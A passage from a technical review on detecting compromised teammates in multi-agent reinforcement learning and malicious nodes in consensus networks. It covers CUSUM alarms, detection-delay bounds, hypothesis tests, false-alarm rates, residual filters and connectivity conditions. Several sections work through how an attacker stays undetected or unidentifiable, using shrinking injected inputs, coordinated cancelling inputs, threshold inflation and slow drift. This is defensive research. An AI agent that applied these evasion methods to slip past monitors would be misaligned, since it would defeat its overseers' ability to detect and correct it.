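With four action dimensions, $m$ is −2 and $\sigma$ is 1.41. This example uses a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 8. A teammate that scores −5 at every step is 2.12 standard deviations below the mean each time, so each step adds 2.12 − 0.5 = 1.62 to the lower sum. The sum is 6.49 after four steps and 8.11 after five, which triggers the alarm. A single −5 from a healthy teammate also adds 1.62, but each ordinary step that follows subtracts about 0.5, so the sum returns to zero after four of them.

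A teammate that always takes the most likely action scores 0, so the upper sum grows by 1.41 − 0.5 = 0.91 per step and triggers the alarm at the ninth step.

The slack determines which deviations the rule ignores. With a slack of 0.5, a teammate whose average score stays within half a standard deviation of the mean, between −2.71 and −1.29, builds up no lasting sum. With no slack, a healthy teammate's sums wander upwards by chance because nothing pulls them back towards zero. Both too little and too much slack hurt detection in Multiwalker, the task in which two-legged robots carry a package. The AUC against random actions was 0.85 with no slack, 0.99 with a slack of 0.5 and 0.55 with a slack of 1. Random actions probably shift the score by less than one standard deviation per step, which is easy to detect over 200 steps if the slack is small and almost impossible if it is large.

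Kazari and colleagues set the slack separately for each task, at 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.05. In nearly every comparison they report, the value they set gave the best AUC of the three they tried or came within 0.03 of the best. If they chose these values from those same results, the published AUCs are slightly too high, because a team facing an unknown attack can't tune the slack to that attack.

They also ran the windowed average on the same Gaussian scores, which isolates the effect of the alarm rule. Against the reward-minimizing attack, the windowed average already reached an AUC of 0.97 or more in every task, so CUSUM had little room to improve. Against random actions, CUSUM raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.995 in Multiwalker and from 0.83 to 0.997 in Pistonball. The windowed average did slightly better than CUSUM against the gradient attack in those two tasks. CUSUM seems to help most when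 the deviation is small but persistent.

### The smallest possible delay

In 1971, Lorden worked out how quickly any rule can detect a change. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he was the first to treat the problem as minimizing the worst-case delay under a limit on false alarms. He measured false alarms by $\gamma$, the average number of steps until one occurs when nothing is wrong.

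The answer depends on how different healthy and compromised behavior look. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of one observation from a healthy teammate and $P_1$ its distribution after the attack begins. The Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$D(P_1 \| P_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_1}\left[\ln \frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}\right]$$

is the average amount of evidence for an attack that one post-attack observation provides, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). If the observations are independent and $\gamma$ is large, the smallest achievable delay is approximately

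$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D(P_1 \| P_0)}$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the bound to text that language models generate and explains it intuitively. A rule that runs for $\gamma$ steps between false alarms has to accumulate $\ln \gamma$ nats before it raises an alarm, and each observation adds $D$ nats, where $D$ is the divergence. With 10,000 steps between false alarms, $\ln \gamma$ is 9.21, so at a divergence of 0.5 nats per step the delay is about 18 steps.

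Making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Increasing the time between them from 10,000 to a million steps raises the delay from 18 to 28 steps. The same trade-off appears in CUSUM when it sums log-likelihood ratios, $\ln(P_1(x)/P_0(x))$. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that, with a threshold $b$, the time between false alarms grows in proportion to $e^b$ while the delay grows as $b/D$. Lorden showed that this version of CUSUM reaches the bound as $\gamma$ grows. Moustakides later proved that it solves Lorden's problem exactly, as *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) recounts.

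The CUSUM that Kazari and colleagues use doesn't have this guarantee because the observer doesn't know $P_1$. It adds up standardized scores instead of likelihood ratios, and the scores record the size of a deviation but not its direction. Suppose an attack shifts the teammate's four-dimensional action by one expected standard deviation, always in the same direction. The divergence is then 0.5 nats, so a detector given the direction would need about 18 steps. The average score moves only from −2 to −2.5, which is 0.35 standard deviations of the score. That is less than the slack of 0.5, so the sum doesn't build up. Losing the direction matters less when the shift is larger. A constant offset that brings the average score to −5 has a divergence of 3 nats, which gives a minimum delay of about 3 steps, compared with 5 for the score-based rule.

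### Why team data break the assumption

The bound and the optimality results above assume independent observations, but the scores in a team are not independent. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge this and say the dependencies are too complex for them to derive an optimal rule. They use CUSUM because it works well in their tests.

A healthy teammate's scores depend on one another because the observer doesn't know everything that affects the teammate's behavior. If the predictor were exact and its history included all the teammate's past actions, the scores would be independent, since each would have the same distribution whatever came before. But a walking robot that steps onto rough ground its neighbor can't sense may behave unexpectedly for ten steps in a row, and each of those steps scores low for the same reason.

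Runs of low scores push the sum up faster than independent scores would, so false alarms come more often than the theory predicts. If neighboring scores have a correlation of 0.5 that fades geometrically, the variance of a long sum is three times as large as under independence. The Gaussian score is also lopsided. It can never exceed 0 but can fall very far below its mean, so the lower sum needs a higher threshold than it would with a bell-shaped score. A team should set its thresholds by running the detector on normal episodes and counting the alarms.

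### Measured delays

Kazari and colleagues (2023) averaged detection delays by counting an undetected attack as lasting until the end of the episode. In the ten-unit StarCraft battle, their detector caught the reward-minimizing attack and the observation attack in under 10 steps on average, with almost no false positives. When the attacks started at a random point in the first half of the episode, the delay was about 20 steps or less. An episode in this battle can last 150 steps, so the team has most of the battle left to respond.

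Detection took longer in predator-prey as a fraction of the 25-step episode. The scores carry almost no evidence in the first few steps, when the attack begins. In terms of the bound, $D$ is tiny at the start, and no alarm rule could make up for that.

The 2025 detector caught the most damaging attacks in under 5 steps on average at a very low false-positive rate, and immediately in Multiwalker. But these averages include only episodes in which it raised an alarm. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 100 attacked episodes after 5 steps each and misses the other 40, and every episode lasts 200 steps. The 2025 definition gives a delay of 5 steps, while the 2023 definition, which counts each miss as the full 200 steps, gives 83. The difference is small for the reward-minimizing attack, which the 2025 detector rarely missed, but a short delay for one of the weaker attacks may reflect only the episodes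 that were easy to detect.

### Testing a model of another agent

A threshold chosen by hand has no obvious meaning, and a value that works for one score may be useless for another. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) replaces it with a statistical test. The observer hypothesizes probabilities for another agent's next action, and the test checks whether the agent's actions are plausible under that hypothesis.

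Their example has an agent with three actions. The observer's hypothesis gives these probabilities over five steps:

| Step | Probabilities of actions 1, 2, 3 | Action taken | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 |

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) uses the same example to show that the observer can't reject the hypothesis outright, because every action it saw had a positive probability under that hypothesis. Only action 1 at step 4, which had a probability of zero, would have refuted the hypothesis by itself. No single action can refute a hypothesis that gives every action a positive probability at every step.

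The actions can still be improbable together. The 2023 normality score for this sequence averages −0.93, while an agent that followed the hypothesis would average −0.29. To judge whether −0.93 is too low, the observer needs to know how often an agent that followed the hypothesis would score that low or lower. With five steps and three actions, the observer can check all 162 sequences that the hypothesis allows. Such an agent would score −0.93 or lower about 0.6% of the time, so the observer would have good reason to doubt the hypothesis.

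This enumeration quickly becomes impossible, since an agent with 20 actions has $20^t$ possible sequences after $t$ steps. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy estimate the distribution by sampling during the interaction instead:

1. At each step, the observer records the action the agent took and draws one simulated action from the hypothesis, which extends a simulated reference sequence.
2. It also draws actions for $N$ further simulated sequences.
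3. It computes a statistic for the real sequence, which is the difference between its score and that of the reference sequence, averaged over the steps so far. It computes the same statistic for each of the $N$ simulated sequences.
4. It fits a curve to the $N$ simulated values and rejects the hypothesis if the real value lies too far from the peak.

The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that the statistic's fluctuation eventually becomes normal if the scores are bounded, but early in an interaction it can be strongly lopsided. Their p-value is the height of the curve at the real value divided by its height at the peak, and they reject the hypothesis when this ratio is below 0.01. This is stricter than rejecting when an ordinary p-value is below 0.01. On a normal curve, the ratio falls to 0.01 at about three standard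 deviations from the mean, where the usual two-sided p-value is about 0.002.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. The agents chose among 2, 10 or 20 actions with randomly generated probabilities. The test often gave the right verdict on close to 100% of steps, and 50 simulated sequences were enough even with 20 actions. One cycle took under 10 milliseconds. But a score that compared only the overall frequency of each action almost never detected a wrong hypothesis, because the random behaviors all use every action equally often on average. Adding either of two other scores, one of them very similar to the 2023 normality score, fixed this.

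The results were weaker when the agents reacted to each other. In 78 two-player games with agents built from simple rules, decision trees or neural networks, the test usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this to the method being passive. If the other player never takes certain actions, parts of a decision tree are never used, and a hypothesis that is wrong only about those parts looks correct. Accuracy improved considerably when the observer's own agent played at random, which reached more of the tree. It stayed fairly low for neural networks, some of which had almost identical action probabilities. In a cooperative team, random play would reduce reward, so a teammate that misbehaves only in rare situations could go unnoticed for a long time.

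Two further obstacles limit the use of this test as an alarm. The accuracy figures count correct steps, so they don't show how often the test would wrongly reject a healthy teammate at least once in 10,000 steps. The method also assumes that the observer can work out from its own history any private information the other agent has, which isn't true when teammates see different parts of a battlefield.

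Still, a hypothesis test can reject every teammate type an observer considers. Assigning probabilities to those types, as Li and colleagues' agents do with cooperative and adversarial types, shows only which one fits best, and Albrecht and colleagues point out that the best fit may be wrong.

### Why most alarms can be false

As attacks become rarer, a larger share of alarms are false, even with a very accurate detector. Suppose 1 episode in 1,000 contains an attack, and a detector has a 99% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 episodes, it would flag 99 of the 100 with attacks and 999 of the 99,900 without, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

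Axelsson made this argument for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), concluding that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's usefulness far more than its ability to recognize intrusions does. The same holds in multi-agent systems, as the following cases show for 100,000 episodes with 100 attacks.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Real alarms | All alarms | Share that are real |
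|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 1,098 | 9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 1,099 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 199 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 109 | 91% |

Catching the last missed attack would barely change the share of alarms that are real, but cutting false positives by a factor of 100 would raise it to nine in ten. According to the delay bound, making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds $\ln(100)/D$ steps to the minimum detection delay, or about 9 steps when the divergence $D$ is 0.5. A 150-step StarCraft battle is long enough for the extra 9 steps. In a 25-step predator-prey episode, the minimum delay would rise from 18 steps to 28, which is longer than the episode.

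It is also hard to confirm that a false-positive rate is this low. Kazari and colleagues ran 500 attack-free episodes for each task in 2025. Even if a detector raised no alarms in them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, if 1 in 1,000 episodes contained an attack, about six in seven alarms would be false. A team that wants to rely on an alarm needs tens of thousands of normal episodes to set the threshold. It may already have these, since the predictors train on up to 20,000, but it should use new ones because a predictor fits its training data better than new data.

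Acting on an alarm from any one observer, as Kazari and colleagues do, also gives each healthy teammate several chances per step to be wrongly flagged. How many false alarms a team can accept depends on what it does with a flagged teammate, since checking a healthy robot again does much less harm than shutting it down.

### Honest changes in the task

The calculations so far assume that normal behavior stays the same. When the task changes, healthy agents behave differently and can set off alarms that no threshold would avoid. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measures how hard it is to detect such a change. Its test task has no attacker, only a speaker that sees the color of a goal and a listener that has to move to the matching landmark based on the speaker's message. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, either the landmarks change color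 or the reward moves to a different landmark.

The detector uses only the team's total reward in each episode. It smooths the rewards over eight episodes, computes how much the smoothed value has been varying, and tests whether the latest ten of these values differ in distribution from earlier ones. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Detector | Change | Delay (episodes) | Alarms before the change |
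|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Reward | 251 | 10.7 |
| Full method | Colors | 262 | 8.3 |
| Smoothed reward only | Reward | 104 | 298 |
| Smoothed reward only | Colors | 52 | 300 |

The simpler detector probably didn't detect anything, although it looks faster. It raised about 300 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or one every 67 episodes. Random alarms at that rate would also come within about 67 episodes of the change on average. The detector raised about as many alarms after the change as before. The full method raised a false alarm about once every 2,000 episodes, so its delays of about 250 episodes are good evidence that it responded to the change. Testing the raw rewards gave almost no false alarms but missed the change in two of three runs for each scenario.

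The detector's settings mattered as much as they do for CUSUM. For the color change, making the variability estimate slower to react cut the delay from 262 episodes to 142 but raised the number of alarms before the change from 8 to 44. When the estimate depended only on the latest change, the detector found nothing.

The color change barely affected the team's average reward, even though it undermined the code that the speaker and listener had learned. An observer that scored the speaker's messages against the old code would probably detect a much larger deviation than a reward monitor would, and it would flag the speaker. A team could pause flagging and retrain its predictors whenever the reward monitor detects a change. But an attack also lowers the reward, so an attacker might trigger the retraining and cause the predictors to treat its behavior as normal.

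## Detecting misbehaving nodes in networked control systems

The detectors described so far have to estimate what a healthy teammate would do. In many networked control systems, engineers wrote the rule that every member follows, so an observer that knows the rule and its inputs can calculate a healthy teammate's next value exactly. The residual is the difference between the value a node reports and the value calculated from the rule. Without noise, a healthy node's residual is zero, so any nonzero residual proves that something is wrong. However, an observer rarely knows every input to a teammate's rule.

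### One node can steer the whole network

Linear consensus is a simple rule for reaching agreement, for example on a common speed for a group of vehicles. Each node holds a number. At every step it sends the number to its neighbors, then replaces it with a weighted average of its own value and theirs:

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t)$$

The vector $x(t)$ lists all the values at step $t$. The entry of $A$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight node $i$ gives to node $j$'s value, and it is zero if node $i$ doesn't receive that value. Each row adds up to 1. With suitable weights, all the values converge to the same number.

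Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, represent misbehavior as an unknown input added to this rule:

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B_K u_K(t)$$

Here $K$ is the set of misbehaving nodes, $u_K(t)$ contains what they add at step $t$, and $B_K$ matches each addition to its node. The model also covers a broken link or a node that uses the wrong weights, because some choice of $u_K(t)$ produces the same values.

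Suppose three nodes all hear each other, use equal weights of 1/3 and start at 0, 3 and 6. Every node should move to 3. If the third node reports 6 again, its residual is 3, and the other two nodes can identify it after one step. If they ignore the residual and keep averaging while the third node keeps reporting 6, their values will converge to 6.

| Step | Nodes 1 and 2 | Node 3 | Rule's prediction for node 3 | Residual |
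|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 6 | 4.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 5.11 | 6 | 5.11 | 0.89 |

The healthy nodes end up at 6, although the average of the starting values was 3. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that one node holding a constant value $c$ does this to any consensus network. If $h$ contains the healthy nodes' values, then

$$h(t+1) = Qh(t) + Rc$$

where $Q$ holds the weights that healthy nodes give each other and $R$ the weights they give the stuck node. Repeated multiplication by $Q$ shrinks any vector to zero, so the starting values stop mattering and $h$ settles where $h = Qh + Rc$. Setting every healthy value to $c$ solves this equation, because each row of $Q$ and $R$ together adds up to 1.

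### When the observer can't hear every neighbor

For example, four nodes, numbered 1 to 4, could form a ring in which each node gives a weight of 1/3 to its own value and to each of its two neighbors' values. Node 1 is the observer and receives values from nodes 2 and 4 but not from node 3, which is opposite it. Nodes 1 to 4 start with the values 0, 9, 0 and 9.

At step 1, node 2 should report (0 + 9 + 0)/3 = 3. Suppose it reports 12. Node 1 can't reject this directly, because 12 would be correct if node 3 had started at 27. It therefore needs a running estimate of node 3's value. Control engineers call a filter that maintains such an estimate an observer; the term "observer filter" keeps it apart from the node that runs it. Pasqualetti and colleagues' detection filter works as follows:

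1. Node 1 takes the reported values of the nodes it hears, including its own, and a guess for node 3.
2. It applies $A$ to these values, which gives a prediction for every node.
3. When the next reports arrive, it subtracts the predictions from them to get the residuals.
4. It replaces the predictions with the reports for the nodes it hears, keeps the prediction for node 3 as its new estimate, and repeats.

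Node 1's initial guess of node 3's value does not have to be right, because the error shrinks to a third at each step. Node 3's next value is a third of its current value plus contributions from nodes 2 and 4, which node 1 knows. If node 1 guesses 27 when node 3 holds 0, the error goes 27, 9, 3, 1. During that time, the residuals of both neighbors are −9, −3 and −1, even though no node has misbehaved.

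Each node needs only one such filter, so the method needs little computation. But Pasqualetti and colleagues note that it can miss an input that decays exponentially, because the residuals then look like the error left by a wrong initial estimate. The method also requires every node to know the whole matrix $A$, and it does not identify which node is misbehaving.

### Testing one suspect at a time

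To identify a misbehaving node, the observer tests whether each suspect's misbehavior could explain all the values the observer received. Suppose at most one node in the ring misbehaves, and node 2 has a fault that adds 9 at every step. Node 1 then receives 9, 12 and 17 from node 2 and 9, 3 and 5 from node 4, while its own values are 0, 6 and 7.

To test whether node 2 could be the only culprit, node 1 does the following:

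1. It stops using the rule for node 2, so that node 2 may have added anything. It still uses node 2's reported values, since node 3 averaged those same values.
2. It works out node 3's values from node 4's reports. Node 4 went from 9 to 3, so node 3 held 3 × 3 − 0 − 9 = 0. It then went from 3 to 5, so node 3 held 3 × 5 − 6 − 3 = 6.
3. It checks these values against node 3's own rule, which predicts (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. The residual is 0.

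The same test with node 4 as the suspect uses node 2's reports, which imply that node 3 held 27 and then 33. Node 3's rule predicts (9 + 27 + 9)/3 = 15 for the second value, so the residual is 18, and misbehavior by node 4 alone can't explain the reports. If node 3 were the only misbehaving node, both neighbors' reports would imply the same starting value for it, but node 2's imply 27 and node 4's imply 0, which leaves node 2 as the only remaining suspect.

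A filter that estimates hidden values correctly whatever a chosen set of nodes adds is an unknown-input observer. A residual generator is a filter whose output responds to some nodes' inputs and ignores others'. Its general form is

$$w(t+1) = Fw(t) + Ey(t), \qquad r(t) = Mw(t) + Hy(t)$$

where $y(t)$ contains the values the observer hears, $w(t)$ is the filter's memory and $r(t)$ is the residual. The designer chooses the four matrices so that the unwanted inputs cancel. The hand calculation above is a small example in which the residual ignores node 2.

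Pasqualetti and colleagues' Complete Identification algorithm applies this to larger networks. If up to $k$ nodes may misbehave, each observer builds residual generators for every group of $k+1$ suspects. An innocent node is cleared when its residual falls to zero, which happens in a group that contains all the culprits. The culprits' own residuals never fall to zero. In an eight-node simulation, nodes 3 and 7 injected random signals, and node 1 cleared node 4 because its residual was zero in the group of nodes 3, 4 and 7.

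The algorithm gives an exact answer after a fixed number of steps, but the number of groups grows quickly. An observer has 35 groups to check with eight nodes and two possible culprits, and 211,876 with 50 nodes and three possible culprits. It must update the filters after every round of messages.

### Why a ring can't identify a malicious node

Suspect tests work against a fault that adds 9 every time, but an attacker can choose the additions so that two tests pass. If node 2 adds $u(0)$ and then $u(1)$, the residual when node 4 is the suspect is $3u(1) - u(0)$. For the constant fault, this was 27 − 9 = 18. If the attacker makes each addition a third of the one before, the residual is zero. The next table shows the ring when node 2 adds 9 and then 3.

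| Step | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 4 | Node 3, if node 2 misbehaves | Node 3, if node 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

Node 1 would receive the same numbers if node 3 had started at 27 and node 4 had subtracted 9 and then 3. It can detect that a neighbor is misbehaving but can never identify which one, however many values it receives. If the additions keep shrinking in the same way, the network settles at 7.875, while the correct average is 4.5 in the first case and 11.25 in the second.

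Whether an attacker can do this depends on the network's connectivity, the smallest number of nodes whose removal would cut some node off from another. Equivalently, it is the minimum number of separate paths between any two nodes that aren't neighbors. A ring has a connectivity of 2. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that every sound node can identify $k$ faulty nodes if the connectivity is at least $k+1$, and $k$ malicious nodes if it is at least $2k+1$.

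| Connectivity | Faulty nodes an observer can identify | Malicious nodes an observer can identify |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (a ring) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

The extra connectivity is necessary against malicious nodes because any $2k$ nodes that separate the observer from part of the network can be split into two groups of $k$. Either group can then send reports consistent with the other group being malicious, as nodes 2 and 4 can in the ring.

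These results hold "generically", meaning for almost every choice of weights. If the weights of a sufficiently connected network prevent a culprit from being identified, a tiny random change to them makes the culprit identifiable with probability one. The guarantee is weaker for faults than for malice. For every group of $k$ faulty nodes, some inputs are identifiable, whereas in the malicious case every possible input is identifiable.

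Pasqualetti and colleagues call a set of nodes malicious if its input is unidentifiable and faulty otherwise, regardless of anyone's intentions. They reason that an unidentifiable input has to satisfy an exact equation at every step, which a random fault would almost never do. A saboteur who just sends noise would therefore count as faulty, so in practice the $k+1$ condition applies to clumsy attackers as well as to broken machines.

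### Recovering the right answer without identifying the culprit

In *Distributed Function Calculation via Linear Iterative Strategies* (2011), Sundaram and Hadjicostis start from what a node needs to compute rather than which teammates it needs to identify. They show that a node can recover every starting value in the network, despite up to $f$ malicious nodes, if and only if at least $2f+1$ separate paths reach it from every node it doesn't hear directly. With almost any weights, this takes at most as many steps as there are nodes. The node can then compute the true average or any other function of the starting values, whatever the malicious nodes do to the running values.

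The condition applies to each node separately, so an attack that confuses one member of a team may not confuse another. In their six-node example, node 4 adds −8 and then −12. Node 1, which has three separate paths from each distant node, recovers all the starting values after three steps. Node 6 has only two paths from node 2. It would have received the same values if node 5 had instead added 4 and then 6 and two of the starting values had been different.

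Identifying the misbehaving nodes takes longer than recovering the values. A node that misbehaves just before the others finish may go unnoticed because its error hasn't reached them yet. This doesn't affect the recovered values, but a team that wants to remove every node that misbehaved in the first ten steps has to run the example network for 13 steps. The search also takes a lot of computation, since the observer may have to try every possible set of $f$ misbehaving nodes.

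In 2007, researchers showed that a connectivity of 2, rather than the 3 required by the $2f+1$ condition, was enough for the other nodes to detect and isolate one malicious node. Sundaram and Hadjicostis explain that this result assumes the malicious node's errors don't fade faster than a certain rate. This assumption can rule out attacks like the one in the ring, where the additions shrink to a third at every step, so a designer who relies on a connectivity of 2 may be unprotected against them.

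### Inputs that leave no trace

In the ring attack, node 1 still detected a problem, but two nodes working together can prevent that. If nodes 2 and 4 both add 9, then 3, then 1, node 1 receives exactly what a healthy ring would have sent if node 3 had started at 27. The network settles at 11.25 instead of 4.5.

Pasqualetti and colleagues define these cases formally. An input is undetectable if some observer receives exactly what a healthy network could have sent it from some set of starting values. It is unidentifiable if some observer receives exactly what a different set of misbehaving nodes could have produced. Every undetectable input is also unidentifiable, but some unidentifiable inputs are detectable, such as the attack by node 2 alone.

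Both definitions compare two possible histories that sound the same to the observer. In the ring, the only difference between the histories is node 3's value, which differs by 27 at the start, by 9 one step later and by 3 after that. The difference shrinks to a third at every step, and the inputs at nodes 2 and 4 stop it from reaching node 1. The factor 1/3 is called an invariant zero of the system. In general, a number $z$ is an invariant zero if there is a nonzero state $x_0$ and an input $g$ such that

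$$z x_0 = A x_0 + B_K g, \qquad C_j x_0 = 0$$

where $C_j$ picks out the values that observer $j$ hears. A network that starts at $x_0$ and receives the input $z^t g$ is in the state $z^t x_0$ at step $t$, and the observer hears only zeros. In the ring, $x_0$ is 1 at node 3 and 0 elsewhere, and $g$ is −1/3 at nodes 2 and 4.

The link to zeros also explains the connectivity conditions. An observer can identify every input from up to $k$ nodes if and only if the system has no zeros for any two candidate groups taken together. Two groups of $k$ contain up to $2k$ nodes, and a network generically has no zeros when the number of misbehaving nodes is below its connectivity. The connectivity must therefore exceed $2k$.

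The damage a hidden input can do depends on the magnitude of the zero. If the magnitude is less than 1, the input fades and shifts the final value by a fixed amount. This is always the case when the observer receives reports directly from every misbehaving node and different inputs produce different reports. If the magnitude is greater than 1, the hidden input can grow. Pasqualetti and colleagues give an eight-node network with zeros of 2 and −2, in which the interference could double at every step without the observer detecting it.

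Knowing which values are plausible helps against both kinds. If the nodes in the ring measure a quantity that can't exceed 20, node 1 can rule out a starting value of 27 for node 3. This exposes the joint attack, and if only one node has misbehaved, it identifies node 2 as the culprit. However, no test can expose a node that starts from a false but plausible value and then follows the rule. Sundaram and Hadjicostis compare this to a vote, in which a malicious member may cast any vote it likes but must not be able to change the votes it passes on.

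An observer that knows every node's starting value can still miss an attack. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe a network in which two nodes add exactly opposite amounts, which cancel before they reach the observer. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) shows that when the detector knows the whole initial state, the only undetectable attacks are those that, like this one, leave the sensor output unchanged.

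The same theory applies outside consensus networks. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) compares static detectors, which use one snapshot of measurements, with dynamic detectors, which also use the equations of motion. Dynamic detectors can catch more attacks, possibly with fewer measurements. Even with a dynamic detector, an unidentifiable attack by $k$ components exists exactly when some set of at most $2k$ components gives the system a zero.

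### Telling every neighbor the same thing

The consensus results so far all assume that a node, misbehaving or not, sends the same value to all its neighbors. The suspect tests rely on this when they keep using a suspect's reported values. If node 2 could report a value of 12 to node 1 and a value of 3 to node 3, node 1 would calculate node 3's next value from a number that node 3 never received.

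The assumption that all of a node's neighbors receive the same value is reasonable for radio broadcasts and for robots that measure each other's positions directly. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches*, point out that it fails when nodes have a separate link to each neighbor, because an attacker can then send them different values. A harmless fault usually sends every neighbor the same wrong value, so neighbors that compare what they received can treat differences as evidence of an attack.

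According to Sundaram and Hadjicostis, agreement over separate links requires at least $3f+1$ nodes and a connectivity of $2f+1$, because a node has to find out what the suspect sent to most of the others. With broadcasts, the minimum number of nodes no longer applies. Pasqualetti and colleagues add that in a fully connected network with broadcasts, a correctly behaving node could identify misbehavior by all the others, since it receives every starting value in the first round.

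*Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025) drops the assumption. Each node may have up to $F$ malicious neighbors, which can send different values to different nodes at every step. The detector uses two-hop information, which also covers the neighbors of a node's neighbors. In the ring, node 1 would use information about node 3 as well as the reports of nodes 2 and 4. The nodes then use the detector's results to choose which neighbors to rely on.

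### Giving up accuracy for local knowledge

The filter and the Complete Identification algorithm both need the whole matrix $A$, which a member of a large network may not have. Pasqualetti and colleagues' third algorithm, Local Identification, works in networks made of tight groups with weak links between them. They write the matrix as

$$A = A_d + \varepsilon\Delta$$

where $A_d$ contains only the weights within groups, suitably adjusted, and $\varepsilon$ measures the strength of the links between groups. Each node builds residual generators for its own group as if the other groups didn't exist.

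Because the groups influence each other, healthy nodes have small nonzero residuals, so the algorithm needs a threshold. It identifies a misbehaving node only if that node's input is large enough to stand out from the influence of other groups. The stronger the links between groups, the larger the input has to be. In a simulated network with three groups and one misbehaving node in each, the algorithm correctly identified the misbehaving nodes after five steps when the links had a strength of 0.01 or less and the inputs were between 0.1 and 3.

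The connectivity condition now applies within each group, so a group must be densely connected to identify its own misbehaving members. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that, however weak the links between groups are, the influence of the other groups eventually prevents correct identification. A node therefore has to identify misbehaving neighbors within a short window, and it misses small inputs that the exact algorithm would have found.

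### Noise

Real measurements contain noise, so a healthy node's residual is rarely exactly zero. Sundaram and Hadjicostis acknowledge that noise makes their test less exact, since the values an observer receives may no longer match what any set of misbehaving nodes would produce. The usual remedy is to flag a node only when its residual exceeds a threshold based on the noise. Early detectors on single robots, which Bossens and colleagues review, compared observed motion with the prediction of a Kalman filter, which combines a model with each new measurement according to how noisy each is.

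*Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) gives the standard thresholds for a residual with Gaussian noise. They lead to these false alarms for one healthy node:

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Healthy residuals within it | False alarms in 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% | about 3,170 |
| 2 | 95.4% | about 460 |
| 3 | 99.7% | about 30 |
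| 4 | 99.99% | about 1 |

The survey also misleadingly treats these percentages as the probability of detecting a fault, which depends on the size of the fault. With a threshold of three standard deviations, a fault that shifts the residual by two standard deviations would trigger an alarm only about 16% of the time.

If noise gives the residual in the three-node example a standard deviation of 0.5, a threshold of three standard deviations is 1.5. The stuck node's residuals of 3 and 2 in the first two steps exceed it, but by the third step the expected residual is only 1.33, because the other nodes have moved most of the way to the stuck value. An observer that misses the first two steps may never raise an alarm. A slow drift is even harder to detect. If all three nodes agree on 3 and one then raises its value by 0.1 at every step, the others follow and the residual settles at only 0.3.

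Some recent detectors adjust their thresholds while they run. In *Resilient Consensus-Based Target Tracking under False Data Injection Attacks in Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), agents track a moving target together, and each compares its own measurement with its prediction before using the measurement. The threshold depends partly on the largest disagreement between any two agents' estimates at the previous step. An agent that rejects a measurement uses the prediction instead, so it keeps working even if its sensor is corrupted. The threshold has two possible weaknesses. An agent can't observe the largest disagreement among all agents from its neighbors alone, and if disagreement raises the threshold, an attacker could cause disagreement so that false measurements pass the check.

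Adding detection tests doesn't always eliminate hidden attacks either. *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) examines a network of sensors that estimate a changing state together, and adds a second detection test to the usual one. An attack must then meet stricter conditions to stay hidden, including that the system itself is unstable. Hidden attacks remain possible at nodes whose own measurements don't reveal the full state. Such nodes are normal in a sensor network, because only the network as a whole needs to observe the full state.

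### Making hidden inputs visible

Several defenses change the system so that the attacker's input can be detected. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) addresses attacks on the commands sent from a control center to a machine. An attack matched to the machine's zeros leaves the output unchanged. The proposed defense runs an auxiliary system, designed to have no zeros, alongside the machine, so the same attack changes the auxiliary system's output. In the ring, the equivalent would be an extra link that lets node 1 receive data from node 3.

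Pirani and colleagues describe a related defense against replay attacks, in which the attacker sends the operator recordings of normal measurements to hide what is happening. The operator adds a small random signal, known as a watermark, to the control commands, and can detect recordings because they don't reflect the latest signal. The watermark slightly reduces the system's performance even when there is no attack.

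### Nonlinear and partly known systems

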